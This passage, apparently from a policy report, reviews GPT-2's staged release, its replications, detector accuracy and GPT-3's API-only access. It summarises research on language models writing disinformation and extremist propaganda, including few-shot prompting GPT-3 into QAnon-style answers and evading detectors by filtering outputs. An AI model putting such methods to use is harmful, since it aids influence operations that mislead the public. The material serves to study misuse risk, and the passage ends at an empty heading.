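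The October result is weaker than it looks. Kreps and McCain expected the gap between the two largest versions to become statistically significant with more respondents. Their averages also don't show how good the best stories were, which matters because a propagandist could pick only those. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million version. The difference and the sample are both small, but this is evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. All the stories continued the same sentence about one ship, and this time nobody read the real article for comparison.

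The staging also helped make the last step look small. The score rose by 0.84, a significant difference, between the 355-million-parameter version released in May and the full model. If OpenAI had gone straight from one to the other, the same survey would have given it a reason to hesitate.

### From belief to opinion

Readers can find a false story credible without changing their views. Kreps and McCain tested this in September 2019 by showing 1,506 people stories about a caravan of Central American migrants heading for the US border. They gave the full GPT-2 the opening sentences of reports from the Huffington Post (left-leaning), the Associated Press (centrist) and Fox News (right-leaning). Each respondent read an original report, a GPT-2 continuation, or the same continuation with a warning that the article might contain false information and AI-generated content. The researchers had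 chosen the best of 20 continuations, so the generated text was close to the best GPT-2 could produce.

Kreps and colleagues then asked about immigration levels and the proposed wall along the Mexican border. They concluded that reading the text "does little to change individuals' policy views". Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever story they had read and whether or not they believed it.

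This is the Cornell work's most important result for the case against release, and OpenAI's November post does not mention it. Misleading news articles were the first worry on OpenAI's February list, and they presumably do harm through what they lead people to think or do. Kreps and colleagues found that GPT-2 could often write stories people believed, but found little sign that the stories changed what people thought or did.

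However, they showed each person only one article, on a subject about which most Americans had already made up their minds. They could not measure the effect of seeing the same claim fifty times, or of reading about an event on which someone has no opinion yet. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain added that changing minds may not be the aim. They wrote that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread disinformation during the 2016 US election, was trying to harden the views people already had. Large amounts of machine-written text might also make people stop listening to the news altogether. Neither effect would show up in a survey that measures changes of opinion after one reading.

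CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later found that short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people shifted some survey respondents' positions on sanctions against China. GPT-3 was a much stronger model than GPT-2, so this does not overturn the more reassuring result on GPT-2 and persuasion, but it suggests that the result would not hold for long.

The abstract of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* also states that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine-written from human-written text, but the questionnaires in the appendix contain no question about who or what wrote the story. In October, some respondents suspected fake news. None suggested that a machine might have written the story, but few people would have thought of that in 2019.

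### Propaganda in four ideologies

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use GPT-2. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie pointed out that extremists often want to flood the comments under a video or forum post with their own views, either to attract recruits or to signal to existing members, and may not want to write fake news. These comments need to express the right ideology and have some connection to the subject, but it hardly matters whether their arguments are sound.

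Researchers collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, generated about 50 texts from each copy and compared their vocabulary. The texts mostly reflected the ideology of their source, and each copy quickly learned that ideology's particular terms. When the researchers used software to sort the texts into four groups by topic, the groups largely matched the four ideologies.

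The copies also made mistakes. The white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity in one passage before returning to attacks on Islam. The researchers traced this to a manifesto whose author had presented arguments against Christianity to refute them. GPT-2 had apparently learned both the arguments and the rebuttals.

The study showed that a small team could adapt GPT-2 to produce recognisable propaganda, but not that any extremist group had done this or wanted to. The researchers planned a survey of experts and ordinary readers, but they had not tested whether the texts would attract or convince anyone. Matching vocabulary is also a fairly weak test. Extremist movements already have plenty of manifestos they can copy for free, so the added danger depends on whether new wording gets past moderators or makes a few people look like many, which the study did not settle.

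### Why 95% detection was not enough

If software could reliably detect GPT-2's writing, websites could remove it, and most of the worries about releasing the model would shrink. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. According to Hugging Face's page for the published detector, *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, OpenAI tested it on 5,000 texts from the web and 5,000 from GPT-2, each a few hundred words long, and it classified about 95% of them correctly.

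Half of the texts in the test were synthetic, but the share on a real website would probably be much smaller, and most of the posts a detector flagged could then be genuine. Suppose that 1% of a site's million posts, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of these finds 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 posts that people wrote, it produces 49,500 false alarms. This false alarm rate is an assumption, but it fits an overall accuracy of 95%. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged posts, or about 16%, are synthetic, so a moderator who deleted them all would delete about five genuine posts for every synthetic one.

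If *s* is the share of posts that are synthetic, *d* the share of synthetic posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written posts that it wrongly flags, then the synthetic share of the flagged posts is *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*). When *s* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*, which is why OpenAI wrote in August that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

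| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Synthetic posts caught | Genuine posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

The 95% accuracy also depended on favourable conditions. OpenAI had trained the detector on output from the same model it was meant to detect. Accuracy varied with the method a user chose for selecting each next word from the model's likely candidates, and OpenAI had found in August that fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text harder to detect. The test did not cover posts of one or two sentences, which give a detector much less text to analyse. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and expected the problem to get worse as models grew. It published the detector to help other researchers, but acknowledged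 that this would also help people evade it. Hugging Face now warns against using it to accuse students of writing their work with ChatGPT.

Middlebury's researchers tried a different detector, Grover, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In a small test, it detected far fewer texts from the fine-tuned copies than from the ordinary GPT-2, but it almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. The researchers argued that Grover could still be useful, because if it flagged even one or two per cent of the texts from a particular network of accounts, that would be grounds for suspicion.

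The arithmetic supports them as long as the search is narrow. Suppose Grover catches 2% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags one human post in a thousand. Across the million posts above, it would flag 200 synthetic posts and 990 human ones. About 17% of its flags would be correct, much the same as with OpenAI's detector. It would miss the other 9,800 synthetic posts. But suppose moderators already suspect a group of accounts and run Grover on a thousand of its posts. They would expect about 20 flags if a machine wrote all the posts, and about one if people did.

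Solaiman and colleagues were more hopeful about evidence outside the text. Large platforms already looked at where messages came from, when accounts posted and how they were connected, and none of that changes when a machine writes the words. The researchers took "some reassurance" from this but did not think it would solve online abuse. Their point is reasonable, and it also weakens the original case for withholding GPT-2, since such defences would work about as well against a published model as against a paid team of writers.

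### The search for misuse

OpenAI reported in November that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, where the sender needs to send many messages and expects few replies, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of planned misuse".

This is more reassuring about amateur spammers than about governments, because OpenAI could not see how people used GPT-2. The model ran on users' own computers, so OpenAI could look only for people discussing misuse and for misuse that others had caught. Amateur spammers trade tips and ask for help in public, so if many of them had taken up GPT-2, some trace would probably have surfaced within nine months. A government running a covert campaign would have had no reason to discuss it in public. If its operators were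 competent, their posts would have looked ordinary, and the detectors of 2019 could not have picked them out of a large website. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

Before the full release, OpenAI had also been able to monitor public use of only the weaker versions, because it had shared the full model just with partners, under contract. It published the full model only eleven weeks after releasing the 774-million-parameter version. Seeing little misuse of the weaker versions over the summer was some indirect evidence that the full model would be safe, particularly since the Cornell scores were so close.

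Solaiman and colleagues thought that the staged release mainly affected people with low or middling skills and resources. OpenAI was best placed to notice misuse by roughly the same group, so its monitoring suited the policy fairly well. Neither was very relevant to election interference by foreign states.

### The full release

OpenAI published the full weights on 5 November 2019. Besides collecting credibility scores and finding no visible misuse, it had compared the two largest versions for bias by reading at least 100 outputs for each of several prompts. Both versions tended to portray criminals as men and to associate God with Christianity, and OpenAI found no significant difference between them on gender, race or religion. As with credibility, the full model seemed to add little to what was already public.

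OpenAI gave another reason, unrelated to GPT-2's safety. Other groups had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule to give future developers a complete example of a staged release to learn from. By then, withholding the full model would have been hard to justify on any view. But the last stage was partly a demonstration, so OpenAI would have had to weigh any evidence against release against its wish to finish it.

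The schedule left little time for such a finding to affect the full release. Cornell ran its three-version survey on 16 and 17 October, less than three weeks before that release, and Middlebury's report also dates from October. In her 2023 paper on release methods, Irene Solaiman, lead author on the 2019 report, wrote that research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and that there is no standard interval between stages.

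Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two language models. They suggested looking at the time and expertise a person needs to produce text of a given quality with and without a model. That is close to a measure of marginal risk and would have been the most useful thing to measure, but none of the partners' published studies did so. At modest cost, someone could have timed one group writing false product reviews by hand and another doing it with GPT-2.

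In August, MIT Technology Review found mixed opinions of the staged release. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called it a useful experiment that had shown how many details a publication decision involves. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had not done much good because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had helped to copy the model, argued that withholding it slowed down work on countermeasures more than it slowed down copying, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI accepted at least part of this argument in November, when it said that it was publishing the full model's code and weights to help people detect text written by GPT-2.

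## 2019: other groups build equivalent models

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, critics expected somebody to publish a copy within a few months. The first full-size copy that anyone could download appeared in late August.

By that month OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and some of them were also releasing in stages. These are the best-documented models from 2019 that were about as large as GPT-2 or larger:

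| Model | Builder | Weights | What happened to the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | 1.5 billion | Shared on request from mid-2019, public in September |
| Leahy's copy | An undergraduate in Munich | 1.5 billion | Leahy decided in June not to publish it |
| OpenGPT-2 | Two master's students at Brown University | 1.5 billion | Public on 22 August |
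| Megatron | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Nvidia published the code but kept the weights |
| CTRL | Salesforce | 1.63 billion | Public in September |

### Grover and the case for releasing a generator

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model built to write fake news on demand. A user supplies a headline, a date and the name of a website, and Grover writes an article to match. The team began work in April and published the paper in late May. Gathering 120 gigabytes of news stories cost $10,000, and two weeks of training cost $25,000.

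The team asked crowd workers to rate articles from propaganda websites and articles that Grover had written from the same headlines and other details. On average, the workers rated the originals 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's versions 2.42.

Zellers and colleagues built this model to study an attack before criminals used it, as computer-security researchers routinely do. They also argued that a generator is the best detector of its own text. To test this, they adapted several language models to label articles as human-written or machine-written, training each model on 5,000 articles of each kind and testing it on 8,000 more.

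| Detector | Weights | Accuracy on articles by the largest Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Grover | 1.5 billion | 92.0% |
| Medium Grover | 355 million | 80.8% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 73.1% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| Guessing | None | 50.0% |

The team's main comparison was between the largest Grover, which scored 92%, and BERT-Large, which scored 73%. But the largest Grover has more than four times as many weights as BERT-Large. A Grover of similar size to BERT-Large scored 80.8%, so about 11 of the 19 points come from size and only about 8 from using Grover.

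Zellers and colleagues attribute those 8 points to how Grover picks words. Because a few odd choices can derail a story, Grover picks each word only from the likeliest ones, which together make up, say, 96% of the probability. Human writers sometimes choose a word outside that group. If each of a person's words has a 96% chance of falling inside it, the chance that *n* words in a row all do is 0.96ⁿ, which is under 2% for a hundred words and practically zero for a whole article. An article without a single unlikely word was therefore probably written by a machine, but a detector can identify this only if it assigns low probability to the same words as the generator. If the generator keeps the unlikely words, its text drifts away from normal language as it gets longer, which a detector can also identify.

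This explanation is a reason to doubt that Grover would detect text from other people's models, and the evidence is mixed. Grover recognised news written by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without having trained on any, but the two models have the same architecture. A detector given only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, plus thousands from a smaller Grover, was around 78% accurate. Without the smaller model's articles, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing.

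Grover did worse outside the team's own tests. Middlebury's researchers had found that it missed most text from their fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. According to *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020), Adelani and colleagues reported that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews they had written with GPT-2. A forger can also run articles through a public detector and post only those that pass. The Grover team tried this and found that the articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

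In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, lead author Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for sharing the model: it was not yet good enough to do significant damage, it was easy to copy, and researchers needed the weights to study defences. He added that a serious adversary would probably train a much larger model. This weakens the claim about detection, because the medium Grover was only 81% accurate at detecting text from a generator about four times its size.

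The team also showed that developers can publish a detector without its generator. From the start, it put detectors of every size and the training code online but withheld the larger generators. Shevlane suggests that an attacker might be able to reconstruct the generator from the detector, since the detector is an adapted copy of it. Even so, the detection argument is a stronger case for giving weights to researchers than for giving them to everyone. Zellers shared the largest model with more than 30 research teams, vetting each applicant by searching for their name on Google.

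### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish his version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the work, and that he had never used this type of model before. Google lent him the computing power for free, which he valued at about $43,000.

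Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and its warnings made the project more attractive to him. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he told Shevlane. By the day after the announcement, he was on a call with Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's researchers. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had published, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously afterwards but was still inclined to publish.

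Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris thought that publishing the weights would do little direct harm. But he argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of letting a worried colleague take more time. Leahy agreed immediately and kept the weights private.

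Leahy lost little by this. As the LessWrong post *the hacker learns to trust* points out, his copy was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. Zellers thought that Leahy had done nearly everything right but used too little text, and that another month and more money would have given much better results. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which published GPT-J.

### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

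Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published OpenGPT-2 two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They had no previous experience with language models and built theirs by modifying Grover's code, so the Grover team's partial release had made copying GPT-2 easier. On most tests, OpenGPT-2 predicted text slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

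Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000, in line with Howard's basic estimate from February. The whole project used $500,000 of free computing power because they trained ten models, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

The students wanted to show that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, so could an attacker. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reaches the same conclusion, at least for attackers with enough skill and computing power. The students also published OpenWebText, their reconstruction of the training text that OpenAI had withheld. It was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

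Salesforce, a business-software company, published CTRL in September. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) called it the largest publicly released language model to date. They began each training text with a label showing its source, so a user could ask for a product review with a particular star rating or a post in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum. Some researchers had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, but this was less reassuring once CTRL and Grover gave users more control.

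Salesforce had the Partnership on AI review its plans for CTRL, considered how people might misuse the model, and attached a code of conduct that it admitted "has no legal force". It argued that science depends on openness and that voluntary bans by researchers had a poor record. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he wrote that they were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access to them.

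The Grover team released its largest generator to the public the same month, saying that this would do little harm now that similar models were available.

### Who helped and who held back

Google supplied computing power for Grover, Leahy's copy of GPT-2, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL. Google rents out chips it designs, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for them because, for a while, such a model was much easier to train on Google's chips than on anyone else's. Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, published code that made it easy to train very large models on them. OpenAI had hoped that the cost of training would limit who could copy GPT-2, but chip companies had a commercial reason to lower that cost.

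Other groups helped OpenAI by holding back their own models. Hugging Face trained its own GPT-2 and said in May that it would not release a larger version before OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the danger of fake news was overstated but followed the same schedule out of respect for its colleagues. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a model with 1.4 billion weights. Nvidia withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed.

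Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to withhold models because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about risk. Universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, and nobody has much power to stop a student who has free computing time.

### Did withholding provoke the copies?

Jack Clark, who had since left OpenAI for Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that there would probably have been fewer replications if OpenAI had just published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong". He named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples.

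Leahy's account supports him, and so does the full title of the Brown students' post, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. CTRL is a weaker example, since Salesforce was separately researching how to make models easier to steer. But the number of copies is not the best measure of harm. If OpenAI had published everything in February, nobody would have needed a copy, but a spammer could have downloaded the full model six months earlier.

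Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so quickly. He took $50,000 as the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 and estimated about $250 for 2024, a 200-fold fall, or a halving roughly every eight months. He called this "napkin math", and it was somewhat optimistic. When Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, trained a GPT-2 that year, it cost $672, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. (The figure of $20 from the same year was for the smallest version.)

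| Date | Cost of one training run | Time and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $43,000 | 168 hours on 32 Google chips |
| 2024 | $672 | 24 hours on 8 Nvidia chips |
| January 2026 | About $73 | 3.04 hours on 8 Nvidia chips |
| June 2026 | About $40 | 1.65 hours on 8 Nvidia chips |

The January figure is Karpathy's, as quoted by Willison (2026). *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026) gives the June record as 1.65 hours, and the $40 figure assumes that the hourly price had not changed. Both times, the new model had to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, which is not quite the same as matching its prose. Each figure covers one successful run and excludes failed attempts, which used most of the Brown students' computing power.

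Clark's argument refutes the case for keeping a model like GPT-2 private permanently, but OpenAI never proposed that. If the price halved every eight months, it would have fallen from $50,000 to about $23,000 over the nine months of the staged release. That drop would have made little difference to students who were getting free computing power.

### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a way to judge whether publishing research does more for attackers or defenders. Publication helps attackers who can use the research but could not have produced it or got it elsewhere, a middle range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". It helps defenders if they did not already have the knowledge, a remedy exists, and the remedy is easy enough to spread.

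Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and users' computers install it automatically. This is why security researchers tend to favour disclosure, and why Shevlane and Dafoe objected when AI researchers borrowed arguments from computer security. They gave pathogens that are hard to vaccinate against as one example of knowledge with no such remedy. Another was a trick, published in 2003, for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary one, which owners could counter only by replacing their locks.

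Machine-written text resembles the locks more than the software, because it exploits people's habit of assuming that a person wrote what they are reading. Large platforms such as Facebook could defend themselves better than most, but had less to gain from publication because they already employed researchers who could build these models. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

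They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, which the Grover team used in September. They argued that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Similar reasoning persuaded Leahy. The principle is good for setting a norm but less helpful to a laboratory whose rivals have already published.

Withholding GPT-2's weights could hinder only a narrow group, people with some technical skill but no access to tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A government could have paid for its own model, and Leahy thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did, given the computing power. Many spammers could not have run GPT-2 even with the weights. Clark later observed that the more annoying misuse spread only once chatbots made the technology very easy to use.

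Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed these people by about four to seven months, and he calls the staged release a partial success. Researchers used the delay to run the first tests of GPT-2's persuasiveness and of detectors, but they did not produce a reliable defence. The effect on large companies lasted longer. In early 2020, after GPT-2 was fully public, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion weights, and did not release them. Shevlane's source at OpenAI said Microsoft withheld the weights because of concern about machine-written text.

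## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 is offered only through an API

On 11 June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI launched an API for a much larger model, GPT-3. It kept the weights on its own servers and gave no date for publishing them. OpenAI had argued for delaying the release of GPT-2, but it now argued for keeping control of GPT-3 for as long as people used it.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. VentureBeat reported estimates that it had cost over $12 million to train and needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory. It was also easier to adapt to a particular job. Users usually had to fine-tune GPT-2, whereas GPT-3 could often pick up the job from a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. This helped small businesses with no machine-learning staff, and it could also help small propaganda outfits.

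### Three reasons, in OpenAI's order

In the questions and answers that accompanied the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models:

1. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. Many of the models were very large and expensive to run, so few organisations except larger companies could have benefited from them. An API would bring them within reach of smaller ones.
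3. An API would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI found it hard to predict what people would do with the models, so it felt safer to start with limited access and widen it than to publish something it could not take back.

OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing. The list omitted disinformation, but OpenAI also banned "intentional deception" on the same page and gave disinformation as an example of the misuse it had feared from GPT-2.

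Only the last reason is about safety. The cost of running GPT-3 was a good reason to offer an API, but it was a poor reason to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have published them as well. The cost argument also did not apply to the smaller GPT-3 models, which a university could have run. Revenue better explains why OpenAI withheld the weights, because any cloud company that had them could have sold the same service.

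The safety reason for withholding the weights had no end date, because controlling access, unlike delaying release, can prevent some harm for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI also no longer had to show in advance that its model was dangerous, because it could monitor what customers did and adjust the rules. This partly answered EFF's complaint that OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 without properly testing the risks. But it also meant that no finding, however reassuring, would oblige OpenAI to publish the weights.

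Developers still use this argument. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists as one risk of open weights that developers can no longer see how people use a model.

### Weights as information and as a tool

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provided a theory for OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 only through an API. Shevlane pointed out that a developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights, which they could copy. He compared this to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order to prevent the product from being used for a weapon.

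He thought that withholding information was a poor way to control a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information would allow only the good ones. Microsoft's researchers had run into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published its weights but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users therefore couldn't use the model until they found a substitute for the code online, which let them use it for any purpose, good or bad.

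In its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI published the smaller versions first because they wrote less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at other tasks. With an API, OpenAI could let customers use its best model to summarise documents while forbidding them to write spam with it. Customers could not retrain the model to get round the rule because they did not have the weights.

### What customers had to show

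OpenAI reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it went live. It asked how risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. It also asked how open-ended the application was, because a website that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt was especially easy to misuse. Developers could make an application safer by having a person check the output, restricting the topics, or limiting the length of inputs and outputs.

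According to Shevlane, OpenAI generally considered it safe to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case on tools for writing social media posts. It did not want developers to build open-ended chatbots, but it would probably have approved one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build such a chatbot by placing a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss a presidential election. GPT-3 would then usually continue the pattern. OpenAI could see the prompts, so in theory it could notice if the developer later removed the restriction.

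According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company first concentrated on long texts because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It therefore set a maximum output length.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Checking all of it would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI relied on software for much of the checking. AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models* describes a filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. OpenAI also required developers to take measures such as verifying users and limiting how much each user could generate.

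OpenAI gradually moved from checking customers in advance to watching them afterwards:

| Date | Who could use GPT-3 | Check before an application went live |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Approved customers in a private trial | Review by OpenAI |
| November 2021 | Developers in supported countries, with no waiting list | Review by OpenAI |
| October 2022 | The same | No wait for approval if the developer followed the policies |
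| November 2022 | The same | No registration |

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* lists the last two changes. In a notice that a user quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI said that a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less "friction". Both claims may well be true, but the change also meant that a harmful application could run until somebody noticed it.

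### Extremist text from a few examples

Outside researchers also had to apply for access. By September 2020, tens of thousands had applied to OpenAI's academic programme. OpenAI admitted very few and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. One of the first groups it admitted was the Middlebury Institute's centre on extremism, which had studied GPT-2 the year before.

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3 could write text that draws people into violent far-right movements. With GPT-2, their research centre had needed a large collection of manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of fine-tuning on a modest rented computer, and everything the model wrote sounded like a manifesto. With GPT-3, a few tweets, paragraphs or forum posts were enough. McGuffie and Newhouse took every published example from the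 first or second attempt at a prompt to avoid picking only the best results.

In one test, the researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a cabal of Satan-worshipping elites. GPT-3 at first gave neutral answers, including that there was no evidence that "Q" was a military intelligence official. The researchers then put three conspiratorial question-and-answer pairs before the same questions, and GPT-3 gave the answers a believer would give, including that Q was a government insider. It could also imitate threads from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, with several users agreeing with one another. When instructed in English, it wrote understandable antisemitic comments in Russian.

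The forum threads are the most worrying result, because a model could make a new forum with three members look busy. McGuffie and Newhouse argued that people become more committed when they seem to belong to a large movement of people who share their views.

They did not test this on readers, but they recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe the text and whether it would have any effect. They also did not score the output or say how many prompts they tried, so the paper shows what GPT-3 could write but not how reliably.

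McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's precautions strong and located the main danger in "unregulated copycat technology", meaning a similar model without filters or supervision. Their view supports OpenAI's decision to keep the weights, though OpenAI had given them access to GPT-3. *Artificial intelligence and extremism*, a report from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, calls their paper "OpenAI's commissioned report". The paper says only that the academic programme made it possible.

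### Georgetown's six tasks

CSET published a broader study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in May 2021. OpenAI had given its researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tried it on six jobs that disinformation campaigns commonly involve:

| Job | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Turn a headline into a medium-length story with a given worldview | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
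| Rewrite a news article to favour one side | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Invent a new conspiracy theory | Imitated QAnon's style easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Write messages aimed at members of a particular group | Credible within minutes when a person helped |
| Change people's opinions | Shifted some survey respondents, with messages chosen by people |

For the rewriting test, the researchers gave GPT-3 five Associated Press articles from 2020. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported on a talk by two of the researchers, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, and quoted GPT-3's version of an article about the attack on the US Capitol. The original headline said Trump had not asked his supporters to disperse, while GPT-3's was "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed". Overall, readers found GPT-3's articles less authentic than real ones.

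In the persuasion test, GPT-3 wrote short messages for and against two policies, the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. After reading five messages against sanctions, twice as large a share of respondents opposed them. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when they already agreed. The sample was 1,171 people according to Dunhill, but around 1,700 according to Infosecurity Magazine.

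This result is more alarming than Cornell's finding that GPT-2's stories about a migrant caravan hardly changed anyone's views. The topics may explain much of the difference, since few Americans had thought as hard about sanctions on China as about immigration. The doubling may also have been less dramatic than it sounds, because a small minority can double and still be a small minority. The researchers measured opinions right after people had read five messages arguing one side, and those opinions may not last once people hear the other side.

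The study did not compare GPT-3's messages with similar ones by human propagandists, so it could not measure how much the model added. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a later experiment that made this comparison. In this preregistered survey, whose plan the researchers fixed in advance, Americans read either articles from real covert foreign campaigns or articles by GPT-3 on the same six topics. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive, which suggests that its main advantage to a propagandist was cheaper writing.

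### Was cheaper writing worth having?

The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) accepted CSET's research but questioned its practical importance. It argued that a person had to sift heavily through GPT-3's output, and that a troll farm could get material more cheaply by writing it or by collecting popular statements from a radical forum. CSET's researchers agreed that GPT-3 needed an operator. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their judgement that no autonomous system could replace all of Russia's Internet Research Agency.

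Sifting through a model's posts can still be cheaper than writing posts by hand. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculated when it is. He used reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms to estimate that a hand-written social media post cost about 44 cents on average. Let *c* be that cost, *a* how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, *m* the cost of generating a post, and *p* the share of generated posts that are usable. Each usable post then costs (*c*/*a* + *m*)/*p*. The model saves money when this is less than *c*, which is roughly when *a* is greater than 1/*p*, since *m* is only about a cent.

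If reviewing is five times as fast as writing and only a quarter of the model's posts are usable, each usable post costs about 39 cents, which saves almost nothing. If half are usable, each costs about 20 cents. Musser treated the speed of review as very uncertain, anywhere from twice to ten times the speed of writing, and concluded that a model generally starts to save money when about 25% of its output is usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

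So a troll-farm worker could have been working sensibly by pressing "generate" over and over, which The Next Web thought unrealistic. But the saving applies only to writing, and Lohn said that the number of social media accounts a campaign needs was a further obstacle. If accounts are what limits a campaign, cheaper writing adds less to the danger. CSET recommended that defenders go after fake accounts instead of trying to identify who or what had written the text.

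### What OpenAI saw

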